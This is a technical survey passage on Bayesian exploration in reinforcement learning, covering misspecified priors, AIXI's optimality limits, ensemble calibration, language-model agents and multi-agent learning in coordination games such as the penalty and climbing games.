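Gu and colleagues tested it on simplified versions of three standard tasks: a pendulum (100 states), a car in a valley (112 states) and a taxi (400 states). They compared five values of $\kappa$ with five other methods, including random actions and rules that spread visits evenly. They used 20 seeds for each and ran 100,000 to 300,000 steps. At the larger step counts, every value of $\kappa$ gave a lower worst-case error than every other method.

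The largest $\kappa$ wasn't always the best. The pendulum's near-upright states are hard to reach, and an agent that focuses almost entirely on the worst rows may use full force to get there and learn little about gentler pushes on the way.

An agent with a known task should not use this rule. It would measure the effects of every action around a trap as carefully as those on the way to the goal, and it would keep returning to the trap to do so.

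### Language models in place of the calculations

These rules need a belief, a way to update it and a way to choose actions, and a language model can approximate each of them in words. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) does this for posterior sampling. The agent's belief is a set of notes on what it knows and what remains uncertain. One language model uses the notes to write a plausible description of the environment, a second acts as if that description were true, and a third revises the notes after each episode. The agent explored well in the word-guessing game Wordle, among other tasks.

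The weakness from the lever example also appeared when Liu and colleagues tested agents on guessing a hidden number code. The posterior-sampling agent submitted only codes that might be correct, so digits it had already found took up places in later guesses. An agent based on information-directed sampling, which used language models to estimate regret and information gain as numbers, first tested all the unknown digits. This brought it closer to the Bayes-optimal policy. The test was preliminary and covered only this game.

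*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its actions by information gain alone. The agent looks for objects in simulated homes, such as a mug that might be in a cabinet or on a countertop. It keeps general hypotheses in plain language ("mugs often appear near the sink") and a probability for each type of place. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts what it might see in each place and how its probabilities would change. The agent then looks where the expected drop in entropy is largest.

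With Llama-70B, the agent completed 76.0% of household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. With GPT-4, it completed 90.0% and came second to a method that completed 93.3%. The agent was also compared with versions of itself that had parts removed.

| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random unexplored place | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Likeliest place, fixed probabilities | 82.8% | 14.5 |
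| Likeliest place, updated probabilities | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Tree search without information gain | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Full agent with information gain | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Most of the improvement over random search comes from starting with sensible probabilities. Information gain adds 2.4 percentage points to tree search and 5 points to looking in the most likely place, though the latter takes fewer steps.

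When the agent learns only whether the object is in the place it checks, information gain and the chance of success don't conflict, because checking the most likely place always provides at least as much information as checking any other. The two rules can differ here because the agent also sees what else is in a cabinet and revises its general hypotheses, or because the language model's estimates are inaccurate. Bae and colleagues treat the calculated gains as a ranking, not as exact quantities. With smaller language models, the imagined observations were often unreliable and the ranking hardly changed as the search went on.

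## When the belief is wrong

An agent can follow any of these rules perfectly and still do badly, because they all take the belief as given. The prior may give the true model too little weight, or the candidates may not include the true model. With neural networks, the agent's approximate belief may also be much narrower than the exact posterior.

### A prior that rules out trying

At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gives model A a probability of 0.05 never tries the unknown lever, even if A is true. Each pull of the safe lever gives a reward of 5, as both models predict, so the probability stays at 0.05 and the agent's predictions about the lever it pulls are always correct.

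This policy is still Bayes-optimal under the agent's prior. A more patient agent would explore at lower probabilities. The threshold is $4(1-\gamma)/(9-4\gamma)$, which is 7.4% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.8% at $\gamma = 0.99$. But for any fixed discount factor below 1, some priors are low enough to prevent the trial. (VPI can also starve a good action, but there the cause is usually a few unlucky observations.)

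The general question is whether a Bayesian agent eventually acts well in every environment it considers possible. An agent with policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal if, in each such environment $\mu$,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. The two values compare the best the agent could do from its current position with what it will actually do.

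The standard test case is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It plans Bayes-optimally under a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, so its candidates include the true environment whenever that environment is computable. Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can still be suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. The key step is to show that the agent eventually stops exploring.

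### Priors that lock in a policy

Belief in an untested danger can stop an agent from exploring, even if it thinks exploration could yield a high reward. In the lever example, the agent might also consider a trap model, in which pulling the unknown lever ends all reward forever. Suppose it gives the trap a probability of 0.51 and gives the remaining 0.49 to model A, in which the unknown lever yields 10 forever. Trying that lever is then worth $0.49 \times 100 = 49$, less than the safe lever's 50. The agent therefore never tries the unknown lever, because pulling the safe one provides no evidence against the trap.

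Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this into a theorem about almost any behaviour. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted averages on the same scale. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the agent's original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever after any other action.
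3. Give this environment a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the original mixture the rest.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the belief predict the same observations, so their probabilities never change. Any other action is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects to earn more than $\varepsilon$ from it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent keeps following $\pi$ even if it expects just over 1% of the maximum reward.

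Such a prior can keep an agent on any bandit arm that gives some reward. It can also keep an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. Leike and Hutter call the priors in their proofs unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. The lever example also shows that ordinary pessimism is enough to keep an agent on a poor policy.

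The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and it looks further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal. Under any of these priors, the agent still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes.

### What restoring exploration costs

Posterior sampling avoids permanent lock-in because the agent doesn't weigh whether a trial is worthwhile. As long as the true model keeps some probability, the agent will keep drawing it and acting on it. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, provided the agent keeps each sampled environment long enough to cover most of its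 discounted future.

Posterior sampling can lose a lot of reward under the agent's own prior. In one of their examples, arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, and one of $n$ other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always pulls arm 1 loses 1 over 100 steps. Posterior sampling never pulls arm 1, just as it never pulled lever C, and loses about 50 while searching for the arm that gives 1.

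Other agents add deliberate exploration to Bayes-optimal planning. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and has a stronger guarantee if its planning horizon is bounded. Simpler schedules don't work in such general environments. For example, an agent that explores at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ can miss an effect that appears less and less often.

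All of this assumes that the agent survives its experiments. A posterior-sampling agent facing the trap eventually draws model A and pulls the unknown lever. By its own belief, it then has a 51% chance of losing all later reward. The agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action in a trap is equally bad and therefore optimal. To guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

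Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the danger is general. They assume that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must then keep trying everything. With probability 1, any given event either happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

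Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who acts more often when the expected information gain is higher. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, while the mentor acts less and less often. However, Mentee loses the guarantee of finding the best policy, and it requires a mentor who already knows how to stay safe.

### Candidates that leave out the truth

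More exploration corrects a prior that gives the true model low probability, at least where mistakes are recoverable, but it can't help if the true model isn't among those the agent considers.

Consider an agent that watches repeated tosses of a fair coin. Before each toss, it can take a sure 0.45 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. It considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and initially gives them equal probability. The bet's expected payment under this belief is 0.55, so the agent takes it, which is the right choice. Perfect information would be worth $0.5 \times (0.45 - 0.30) = 0.075$.

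After 50 typical tosses, 25 of them heads, the odds in favour of the 30% coin are

$$\left(\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)^{25} \approx 900 \text{ to } 1.$$

The agent now expects about 0.30 from the bet and takes the 0.45 instead, losing 0.05 per toss on average. The value of perfect information has fallen to about 0.0004. The agent sees every toss whether or not it bets, but the data have moved it from the right choice to the wrong one, and further tosses make it more certain.

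The posterior settles on the candidate nearest to the truth, where the measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P_0(y) \ln \frac{P_0(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Here $P_0$ is the true distribution and $P$ the candidate's. The divergence is 0.087 for the 30% coin and 0.223 for the 80% coin. The log-odds grow by the difference, 0.136 per toss, so 50 tosses add 6.8, which multiplies the odds by about 900. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) traces the early study of this behaviour to Berk in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to infinite-dimensional models. The candidate nearest the truth may not be the most useful one. In this example, the 80% coin is further from the truth but leads to the right bet.

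In an MDP, the distance also depends on where the agent goes. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the nearest model as the one with the lowest average divergence over the states and actions in the data. When an agent gathers its own data, its belief therefore affects which wrong model looks best.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes an agent that uses posterior sampling to choose between two arms when both of its models are wrong. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Model P predicts average rewards of 3 from arm 1 and 1 from arm 2, and model Q predicts the reverse. The agent's eventual beliefs depend on the true averages.

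| True averages, arms 1 and 2 | Arm 1's rewards favour | Arm 2's rewards favour | Long-run belief | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 1.5 | P | P | Settles on P | None |
| 2.5 and 4 | P | Q | Settles on P or Q, depending on early luck | 1.5 per step if it settles on P |
| 1.5 and 1 | Q | P | Never settles | 0.5 on a third of steps |

Dai and colleagues call the second case self-confirming, since acting on either model produces evidence for it. In the third, self-defeating case, each model predicts a reward of 3 from the arm it ranks highest, but whichever arm the agent tries yields less than predicted. A firm with two wrong models of demand might likewise settle on one price forever, or keep switching between two prices although demand never changes. In both cases regret can grow in proportion to time, even though posterior sampling would be asymptotically optimal if the true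 model were among the candidates.

PhyB, the offline method from Lin and colleagues, depends on the same condition. Its lower bound on the true return holds if the true dynamics are among the sampled networks. Lin and colleagues argue that good data and a large pool make this easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for ten neural networks imitating a continuous system. The bound also allows for the true dynamics being missing from the pool. If they are certain to be missing, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ it allows an error of up to 1,620 times the distance between the true dynamics and the nearest network, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. With rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if the nearest network is extremely close.

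### Wider classes, tempering and misfit checks

One remedy is to include more candidates in the prior. If the agent had given a fair coin a prior probability of 1%, the same 50 tosses would have raised it to about 61%. A prior over all possible biases would also work, giving a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. But larger classes take more data to learn and more computation to plan with, as BEETLE's results on the full chain showed. Even AIXI, which has the widest computable class, can fail because of how it weights the candidates.

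Tempering slows the update by raising the posterior to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At a temperature of $T = 5$, the odds after 50 tosses would be about 4 to 1 instead of 900 to 1, and perfect information would still be worth 0.07. This only delays the problem, because the odds would reach 900 to 1 after 250 tosses.

In practice, the opposite adjustment can help. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) ran Bayesian deep Q-learning on small versions of Atari games, using a posterior over the weights of a network that predicts Q-values. Lower temperatures, which make the agent more confident, gave better results, even in the game where they had tuned the other settings at the standard temperature of 1. The standard temperature should do best on average if the prior and likelihood are correct, so they treat the result as a sign that one or both are wrong.

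Van der Vaart and colleagues found evidence against both the usual normal prior over network weights and the usual normal likelihood. Trained networks had more extreme weights than the normal prior allows for. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, fitted better and improved performance with little overhead. The likelihood is harder to fix. Bayesian methods usually assume that the difference between a predicted Q-value and its updated target is normally distributed. Van der Vaart and colleagues trace this assumption to Bayesian Q-learning, and statistical tests on 19 environments often contradicted it. There is little reason to expect a normal distribution, because most rewards are zero in many benchmarks and the values of successive states depend on the same future rewards.

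Such tests can catch errors that Bayes' rule can't, because the rule only compares candidates with each other. The 30% coin would average 15 heads in 50 tosses and has about a 0.2% chance of producing 25 or more. The 80% coin fits even worse. Ross and Pineau's agent uses a check of this kind, a likelihood threshold, to decide when to draw new graphs. A failed check doesn't show which candidate to add, and no check can reveal a mistake about a lever the agent never pulls.

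### Ensembles that agree too much

Even if the prior and the candidates are sound, the agent may compute its posterior badly. If the posterior is too wide, the agent wastes trials. An overconfident agent, whose posterior is too narrow, may never try the best action, and van der Vaart and colleagues consider this the more serious error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared the disagreement among five networks with their prediction error, using an ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. On 20 stretches of recorded movement, the disagreement was a good guide to where the predictions were worst, and its rank correlation with error was 0.90 at 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation of normally distributed errors, 68% of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. Only 16% did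 after one step, and 4.6% at 100 steps.

Part of the problem was that the five networks shared 89% of their parameters and each received the group's average prediction as input at every step, so their errors couldn't diverge. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure at 100 steps to 33%. In ensembles that Singh trained himself and ran this way, the figure was 48% for fully separate networks and 42% for those with shared parts. Singh also points out that disagreement can't measure an error that every member makes, so an ensemble doesn't protect against the true model being missing.

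The factor needed to reach 68% was 6.6 after one step and 42 at 368 steps, so an agent using disagreement as a bonus could not correct the error with a single change to the bonus's weight. VPI is especially sensitive to the scale because it compares the spread directly with differences in reward. In an earlier example, a rival with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 scored 10.15 against a favourite worth 10. If the agent underestimated that standard deviation by a factor of 6.6, the rival would score 9.01 and the agent would not try it. Singh trained no policy, so the effect on real behaviour is still unknown.

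Rescaling helps somewhat. With a separate factor for each number of steps, about the right share of true values fell within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%. Results were mixed on recordings the networks had not trained on.

In models that work from camera images, disagreement can be even more misleading. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of model used in Dreamer, a well-known learner that plans in a compressed description of its observations. Starting from unfamiliar situations in four simulated tasks, the model predicted 50 steps ahead. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar situations, while the errors in predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards familiar situations, where the ensemble agreed, and they also overestimated reward. Even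 ranking predictions by disagreement fails in this case, since a long and badly wrong prediction can look as safe as a good one.

Other recent work is more favourable to ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that an ensemble whose networks differ only in training randomness misses the uncertainty that comes from having one particular dataset, but in its experiments training randomness accounted for more of the uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) treats disagreement as a reliable sign of unfamiliar data but still rescales it, because its size depends on the task. This is close to Singh's conclusion. An alternative is to replace the ensemble with a network designed to represent its own uncertainty. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found, in a comparison on an artificial prediction task, that such networks gave better calibrated uncertainty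 with a suitable prior over functions.

### The argument over priors

A common objection to Bayesian exploration is that its results depend on an arbitrary prior. Leike and Hutter's theorem supports this objection. It shows that almost any policy is optimal under some prior, so calling an agent Bayes-optimal conveys very little unless its prior is known. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen and colleagues, one participant asked why the paper didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality, since a Bayes-optimal agent can decide that an experiment is too dangerous. The reply was that how much such an agent explores, and how safely, depends entirely on its prior.

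Defenders reply that other methods also make assumptions, but less openly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues observe that non-Bayesian learners often use a penalty to keep their estimates from fitting a few data points too closely, and that nobody has a clear rule for choosing its size. Exploration bonuses have the same problem, since the weight that worked best for Kolter and Ng was far below the one their theorem required. An optimistic agent assumes that unknown actions are worth trying, which is a strong assumption when the environment may contain traps. A prior at least expresses these assumptions as probabilities that people can inspect and dispute.

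The reply shows that every explorer needs assumptions, but some assumptions are riskier than others. MBIE-EB's guarantee holds regardless of prior beliefs, while a Bayes-optimal agent's guarantee covers only its average performance over its prior. That average is a better guide to performance when the prior comes from real knowledge, such as records of similar environments.

The prior also matters more in some cases than in others. With the two original levers and $\gamma = 0.9$, probabilities of 10%, 30% and 90% for model A all lead to the same first pull. A designer who can't decide between 5% and 10%, which lie on either side of the threshold, could make the agent try the unknown lever once. This lowers the discounted return by 4 if model B is true and raises it by 50 if model A is. But if the lever might be a trap, the agent could lose everything in the forced trial, so the designer has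 to decide how likely a trap is.

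## Adding beliefs about other agents

When agents share an environment, the result of one agent's action also depends on what the others do, which it doesn't know in advance. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agent therefore keeps a probability distribution over the strategies its partners might follow, alongside its distribution over environment models, and uses both to decide whether exploration is worthwhile.

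### Stochastic games and equilibria

A stochastic game extends an MDP to several agents. In each state, all the agents choose actions at the same time, and their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state and of each agent's reward. A stochastic game with only one state is called a repeated game, because the agents face the same choice each time. In an identical-interest game, all agents receive the same reward, so they only need to coordinate.

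A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which may be random and may depend on what has happened so far. If the others' strategies depend only on the current state and never change, an agent can treat its partners as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the resulting transition probabilities for agent $i$ as

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

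where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else and $\pi_{-i}$ for their strategies. Averaging the rewards in the same way gives an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy is a best response to the partners. The conversion fails once the partners start learning, because the averages then change over time.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In an identical-interest game, the best joint strategy is always an equilibrium, because any change that raised one agent's reward would raise everyone's, and no joint strategy gives a higher reward. But poor equilibria can also exist. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents get nothing if both choose action 0, a large reward if both choose action 1, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, however large the reward for both choosing 1, because an agent that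 switches alone gets the penalty.

### The penalty game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces a slightly larger version. Agent A chooses a row, agent B chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell. With a penalty of −20, the rewards are:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| a1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
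| a2 | −20 | 0 | 10 |

Three joint actions are equilibria. Two have a payoff of 10, and the safe one in the middle has a payoff of 2. The agents can't use the payoffs to choose between the two better equilibria, and they receive a penalty of 20 if they aim for different ones.

Suppose A knows the payoffs but not what B will do, and gives each of B's actions a probability of one third. Each of the risky actions, a0 and a2, is worth $(10 + 0 - 20)/3 = -3.33$, and the safe action a1 is worth $2/3 = 0.67$. If A is sure that B never plays the safe action, a1 is worth 0, and a risky action that B matches with probability $p$ is worth $10p - 20(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3. With a penalty of −100, $p$ would have to be above 10/11.

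A can estimate these probabilities with fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s. The agent counts how often its partner has played each action, treats the frequencies as the partner's fixed random strategy, and plays a best response to it. Its belief is the Dirichlet belief from earlier, applied to the partner's actions instead of successor states. If A starts with an imaginary count of one for each of B's actions and then sees b0 twice, the counts are 3, 1 and 1. Action a0 is now worth 2 and a1 is worth 0.4, so A switches to a0.

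When agents know the payoffs and have identical interests, their beliefs under fictitious play converge to the set of equilibria, but not necessarily to a good equilibrium. In the penalty game, two agents that start with equal counts both play safe in the first round. This raises each agent's estimate of the probability that the other will play safe, so both play safe in every later round and earn 2 a round instead of 10.

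Agents that have to learn the payoffs explore at first, and may find something better. Claus and Boutilier combined fictitious play beliefs with Q-values for joint actions and found that the chance of reaching a good equilibrium fell steeply as the penalty grew. While both agents still choose more or less at random, a0 and a2 often lead to the penalty, so both learn to avoid them. Later, the agents are slow to change, because a belief built on hundreds of observations takes many contrary ones to shift.

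The climbing game has one equilibrium worth 11, in a corner of the payoff matrix next to penalties of −30, and a second worth 7. In the run the paper shows, the learners first settled on a joint action worth 5, then moved to one worth 6 and finally to the equilibrium worth 7, but never reached the one worth 11.

Researchers still use such games as tests. *QSIM* (2026) includes the climbing game because many algorithms still converge to a safer equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), a standard learning method reached the better equilibrium of a related game, Stag Hunt, from 27.0% of starting points, while a method that accounted for the other agent's learning reached it from 42.6%. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating the partner's strategy by representing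 strategies as computer programs. A language model reads the partner's program before writing one in response.

### A belief about games and strategies

The belief state of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier has four parts:

$$b = \langle P_M,\ P_S,\ s,\ h \rangle.$$

$P_M$ is a distribution over possible games, each defined by its transition and reward probabilities. $P_S$ is a distribution over the strategies the other agents might be using. The current state is $s$, and $h$ is the part of the history the agent needs to predict its partners' actions. For example, if the agent thinks a partner may react to the last two joint actions, $h$ contains those two.

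Suppose that in state $s$ the agents take joint action $a$, receive reward $r$ and land in state $t$. Bayes' rule then updates the two distributions separately:

$$P_M'(m) \propto P(t, r \mid a, m)\, P_M(m), \qquad P_S'(\sigma_{-i}) \propto P(a_{-i} \mid s, h, \sigma_{-i})\, P_S(\sigma_{-i}).$$

The agent uses the environment's behavior as evidence about the game $m$ and its partners' actions, which it must be able to see, as evidence about their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. The published paper implies that the agent also sees its partners' rewards, but Chalkiadakis says in *Georgios Chalkiadakis' Home Page* that this is a mistake and that the analysis never used the assumption.

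Keeping independent distributions over games and strategies makes the updates simple, but the agent then learns nothing about the payoffs from B's preference for an action, even though that preference may be informative. If B has been learning the same game and keeps playing b0, that suggests b0 has a high payoff.

For the game, the agent uses Dirichlet counts as before, with one row for each state and joint action. The number of rows grows quickly as agents are added, and a second agent would increase the 56-state maze's transition rows from 224 to 896. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the belief about partners remains manageable under assumptions such as independence between the partners' strategies.

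To choose an action, the agent averages over what the partners might do as well as over what the environment might do:

$$Q(a_i, b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i} \mid b) \sum_{t} P(t \mid a, b) \sum_r P(r \mid a, b)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(b')\,\big], \qquad V(b) = \max_{a_i} Q(a_i, b),$$

where $a$ is the joint action made up of $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$, and $b'$ is the belief state after both updates. This is the Bellman equation of a Bayes-adaptive MDP with the partners added, so it again needs no exploration bonus. An action can now raise later rewards by teaching the agent about the game, by teaching it about its partners, or by changing what the partners do next.

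The penalty game shows how the last two work. The payoffs are known and both agents have been playing safe. A thinks that B either always plays b1 or copies whatever A did in the previous round, answering a0 with b0. Playing a0 for two rounds tests this. In the first round, B still plays b1 and both agents earn nothing. In the second, a copier plays b0 and both earn 10, while a stubborn partner plays b1 and they earn nothing again. After that, A knows which partner it has, and they earn either 10 or 2 a round from then on. If $p$ is the probability that B is a copier, the test at a discount factor of 0.95 is worth

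$$0.95 \times 10p + 0.95^2\,\big[200p + 40(1-p)\big] = 36.1 + 153.9p,$$

and playing safe forever is worth 40. The test pays if $p$ is above about 2.5%. At a discount factor of 0.75, it pays only if $p$ is above about 14%.

Strategies that depend on history make this kind of reasoning possible, but they are hard to represent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had already studied agents with beliefs over such strategies in 1993. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier allow such strategies in their equations but use only fictitious play beliefs in their experiments. They leave finding richer beliefs that a computer can handle as an open problem.

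*A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) extends the proof by Poupart and colleagues to any partner model with a set of unknown parameters and to any prior over them. With shared parameters, an agent can use what a partner does in one state to predict what it will do in another, which is impossible with separate Dirichlet counts for each state. In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010) studied agents that are uncertain about their partners' abilities rather than their strategies. These agents repeatedly form teams to carry out tasks and learn from the results how capable their partners are.

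### Two approximations

Solving the full equation is as hard as any other exact planning over beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations, BOL and BVPI.

BOL looks one step ahead in belief space. For each of its own actions, the agent considers every possible reply, next state and reward, and works out the belief that would follow. It then values that belief as if it would never learn anything more. In a repeated game with fictitious play beliefs this is easy, because an agent that has stopped learning keeps playing whichever action has the highest expected reward. The value of an action is therefore

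$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a_i'} \bar r(a_i' \mid b')\Big],$$

where $\bar r(a_i' \mid b')$ is the expected reward of $a_i'$ under the new belief. This is the knowledge gradient from the section on cheaper rules, applied to joint actions, so BOL also ignores experiments that need more than one result to change the agent's choice.

In a game with several states, BOL has to sample and solve MDPs for every belief that might follow the next step. With $A$ joint actions, $R$ rewards and $S$ states, there can be $A \times R \times S$ such beliefs. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore used it only in repeated games.

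BVPI applies the VPI rule of Dearden and colleagues to games, using naive global sampling. The agent draws a few games from $P_M$ and solves each one as an MDP, with the partner's actions averaged over $P_S$. The rest of the calculation, including the assumption of perfect information, is the same as for a single agent. The agent solves MDPs only for its current belief, which usually makes BVPI faster than BOL.

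### What the approximations leave out

BVPI samples games but not strategies. It uses the same average partner in every sampled game, so an action's Q-values can differ between samples only because the games differ. If the agent knew the payoffs, all the samples would be identical and every gain would be zero, however unsure the agent was about its partner. The information term therefore measures only the value of learning about the game.

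This omission does little harm in the repeated games. The agent sees its partner's action whatever it does itself, so if the partner's strategy doesn't depend on history, all of the agent's actions are equally informative about that strategy. BOL does update its belief about the partner when it looks ahead, but for the same reason, these updates give it little reason to prefer one action to another.

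The omission matters when the agent can learn about its partner only in certain places. Suppose that A can take a safe payoff of 6, or enter a state where the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. A believes that B always chooses the same one of two actions there, and considers both equally likely. BVPI averages the two possibilities into a partner that picks at random, so entering has an expected payoff of 0 in every sampled game. But one visit would reveal B's choice, and A could then match it to earn 10 every time. The visit lowers A's expected payoff by 6 in the first round and raises it by 4 in each later round, so it is worthwhile if a reward keeps more than 60% of its value with each round of delay. BVPI gives A no reason to make the visit unless A is also unsure about the payoffs.

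Fictitious play beliefs cause another problem, in both BOL and BVPI. An agent with these beliefs expects its partner to keep choosing from the same distribution whatever happens, so it cannot consider that playing a0 for a while might persuade B to play b0. In the copier example, A with these beliefs would assign b0 a probability close to zero after a long safe period and would never try the test.

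Chalkiadakis and Boutilier say their general model accounts for an agent's effect on other agents' future behaviour, and their equations allow for it. Their experiments can't show how much this helps, because none of the tested agents could reason about its own influence.

### Penalty game results

In every experiment, two agents of the same type played each other, and the results cover 30 runs. The BVPI agents sampled five games each time they estimated VPI, so a possibility with a 10% probability is missing from all five about 59% of the time.

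Chalkiadakis and Boutilier made the rewards of the penalty game random, with the means shown above, so an agent couldn't learn a payoff from one try. The Bayesian agents began by treating every possible reward as equally likely for each joint action. Their imaginary counts for each of the partner's actions started at either 0.1 or 1.

They compared the Bayesian agents with four others. The first, optimistic Boltzmann exploration, values an action by the best reward it could bring if the partner played the matching action. It gives a0 and a2 a value of 10 whatever the penalty, and two such agents choosing between them at random earn an average of −5 a round. The second, the combined version, mixes this optimistic value with the expected value under fictitious play beliefs. With equal weights and a uniform belief, it gives a0 a value of $(10 - 3.33)/2 = 3.33$ and a1 a value of $(2 + 0.67)/2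 = 1.33$, so it also favours the risky actions. The third, by Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko, is also optimistic but doesn't observe the partner's actions. The fourth, WoLF-PHC, by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso, has no special method for choosing among equilibria. It shifts its strategy gradually towards the action with the highest Q-value and adjusts faster when it is doing badly.

With a penalty of −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the three optimistic methods reached a good equilibrium in nearly every run. BVPI reached a good equilibrium in 25 runs, the safe one in one run, and none in four. BOL reached a good equilibrium in 14 runs and the safe one in 16. Yet both Bayesian methods collected significantly more discounted reward than the optimistic methods, which incurred too many penalties before they coordinated.

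BOL fell back on the safe equilibrium more often than BVPI, which is consistent with how the two methods value information. BOL values an experiment only by what one result would change, while BVPI values it as if it gave perfect knowledge. BVPI's overestimate may have helped here by making it keep trying the risky actions.

At a discount factor of 0.75, WoLF-PHC earned more than BVPI. WoLF-PHC reached a good equilibrium in every run, while BVPI reached the safe equilibrium in four runs and no equilibrium in five. This is awkward for the Bayesian approach, which is supposed to be good at earning reward while learning, because heavier discounting makes early rewards count for more.

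Chalkiadakis and Boutilier then raised the mean penalty to −100 and made the rewards more variable, keeping the discount factor at 0.95. WoLF-PHC and the combined method still reached a good equilibrium every time, but the other two optimistic methods never converged. All four did badly on discounted reward, but the Bayesian agents did much better.

Some of the Bayesian agents in this test had informative priors, which limited each joint action's reward to a small range around the truth. These agents earned more than those without such priors, but BOL still ended in the safe equilibrium in 22 runs and BVPI in 23. Knowing the payoffs better doesn't help an agent with fictitious play beliefs find the good equilibrium. The agent mainly learns how bad a mismatch is, and BVPI loses some of the payoff uncertainty that gives it a reason to try a0 or a2.

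### Chain World and Opt In or Out

Two further experiments used games with several states and compared BVPI with WoLF-PHC only.

Chain World is the chain from the single-agent experiments, adapted for two agents. If both choose action a, they move one state forward, and at the fifth state they earn 10 each time they both choose a. If both choose b, they earn 2 and return to the start. If their choices differ, they stay where they are and earn nothing. Each agent's action has the opposite effect 10% of the time.

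BVPI earned more than WoLF-PHC at both discount factors. It learned the optimal policy of always moving forward in 7 of 30 runs at a discount factor of 0.99 and in 3 runs at 0.75. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier interpret the difference as greater caution when later rewards count for less. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap of this size would arise about 30% of the time even if discounting had no effect. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the fifth state, although in two runs at 0.75 it reached it by chance early enough to learn the optimal policy.

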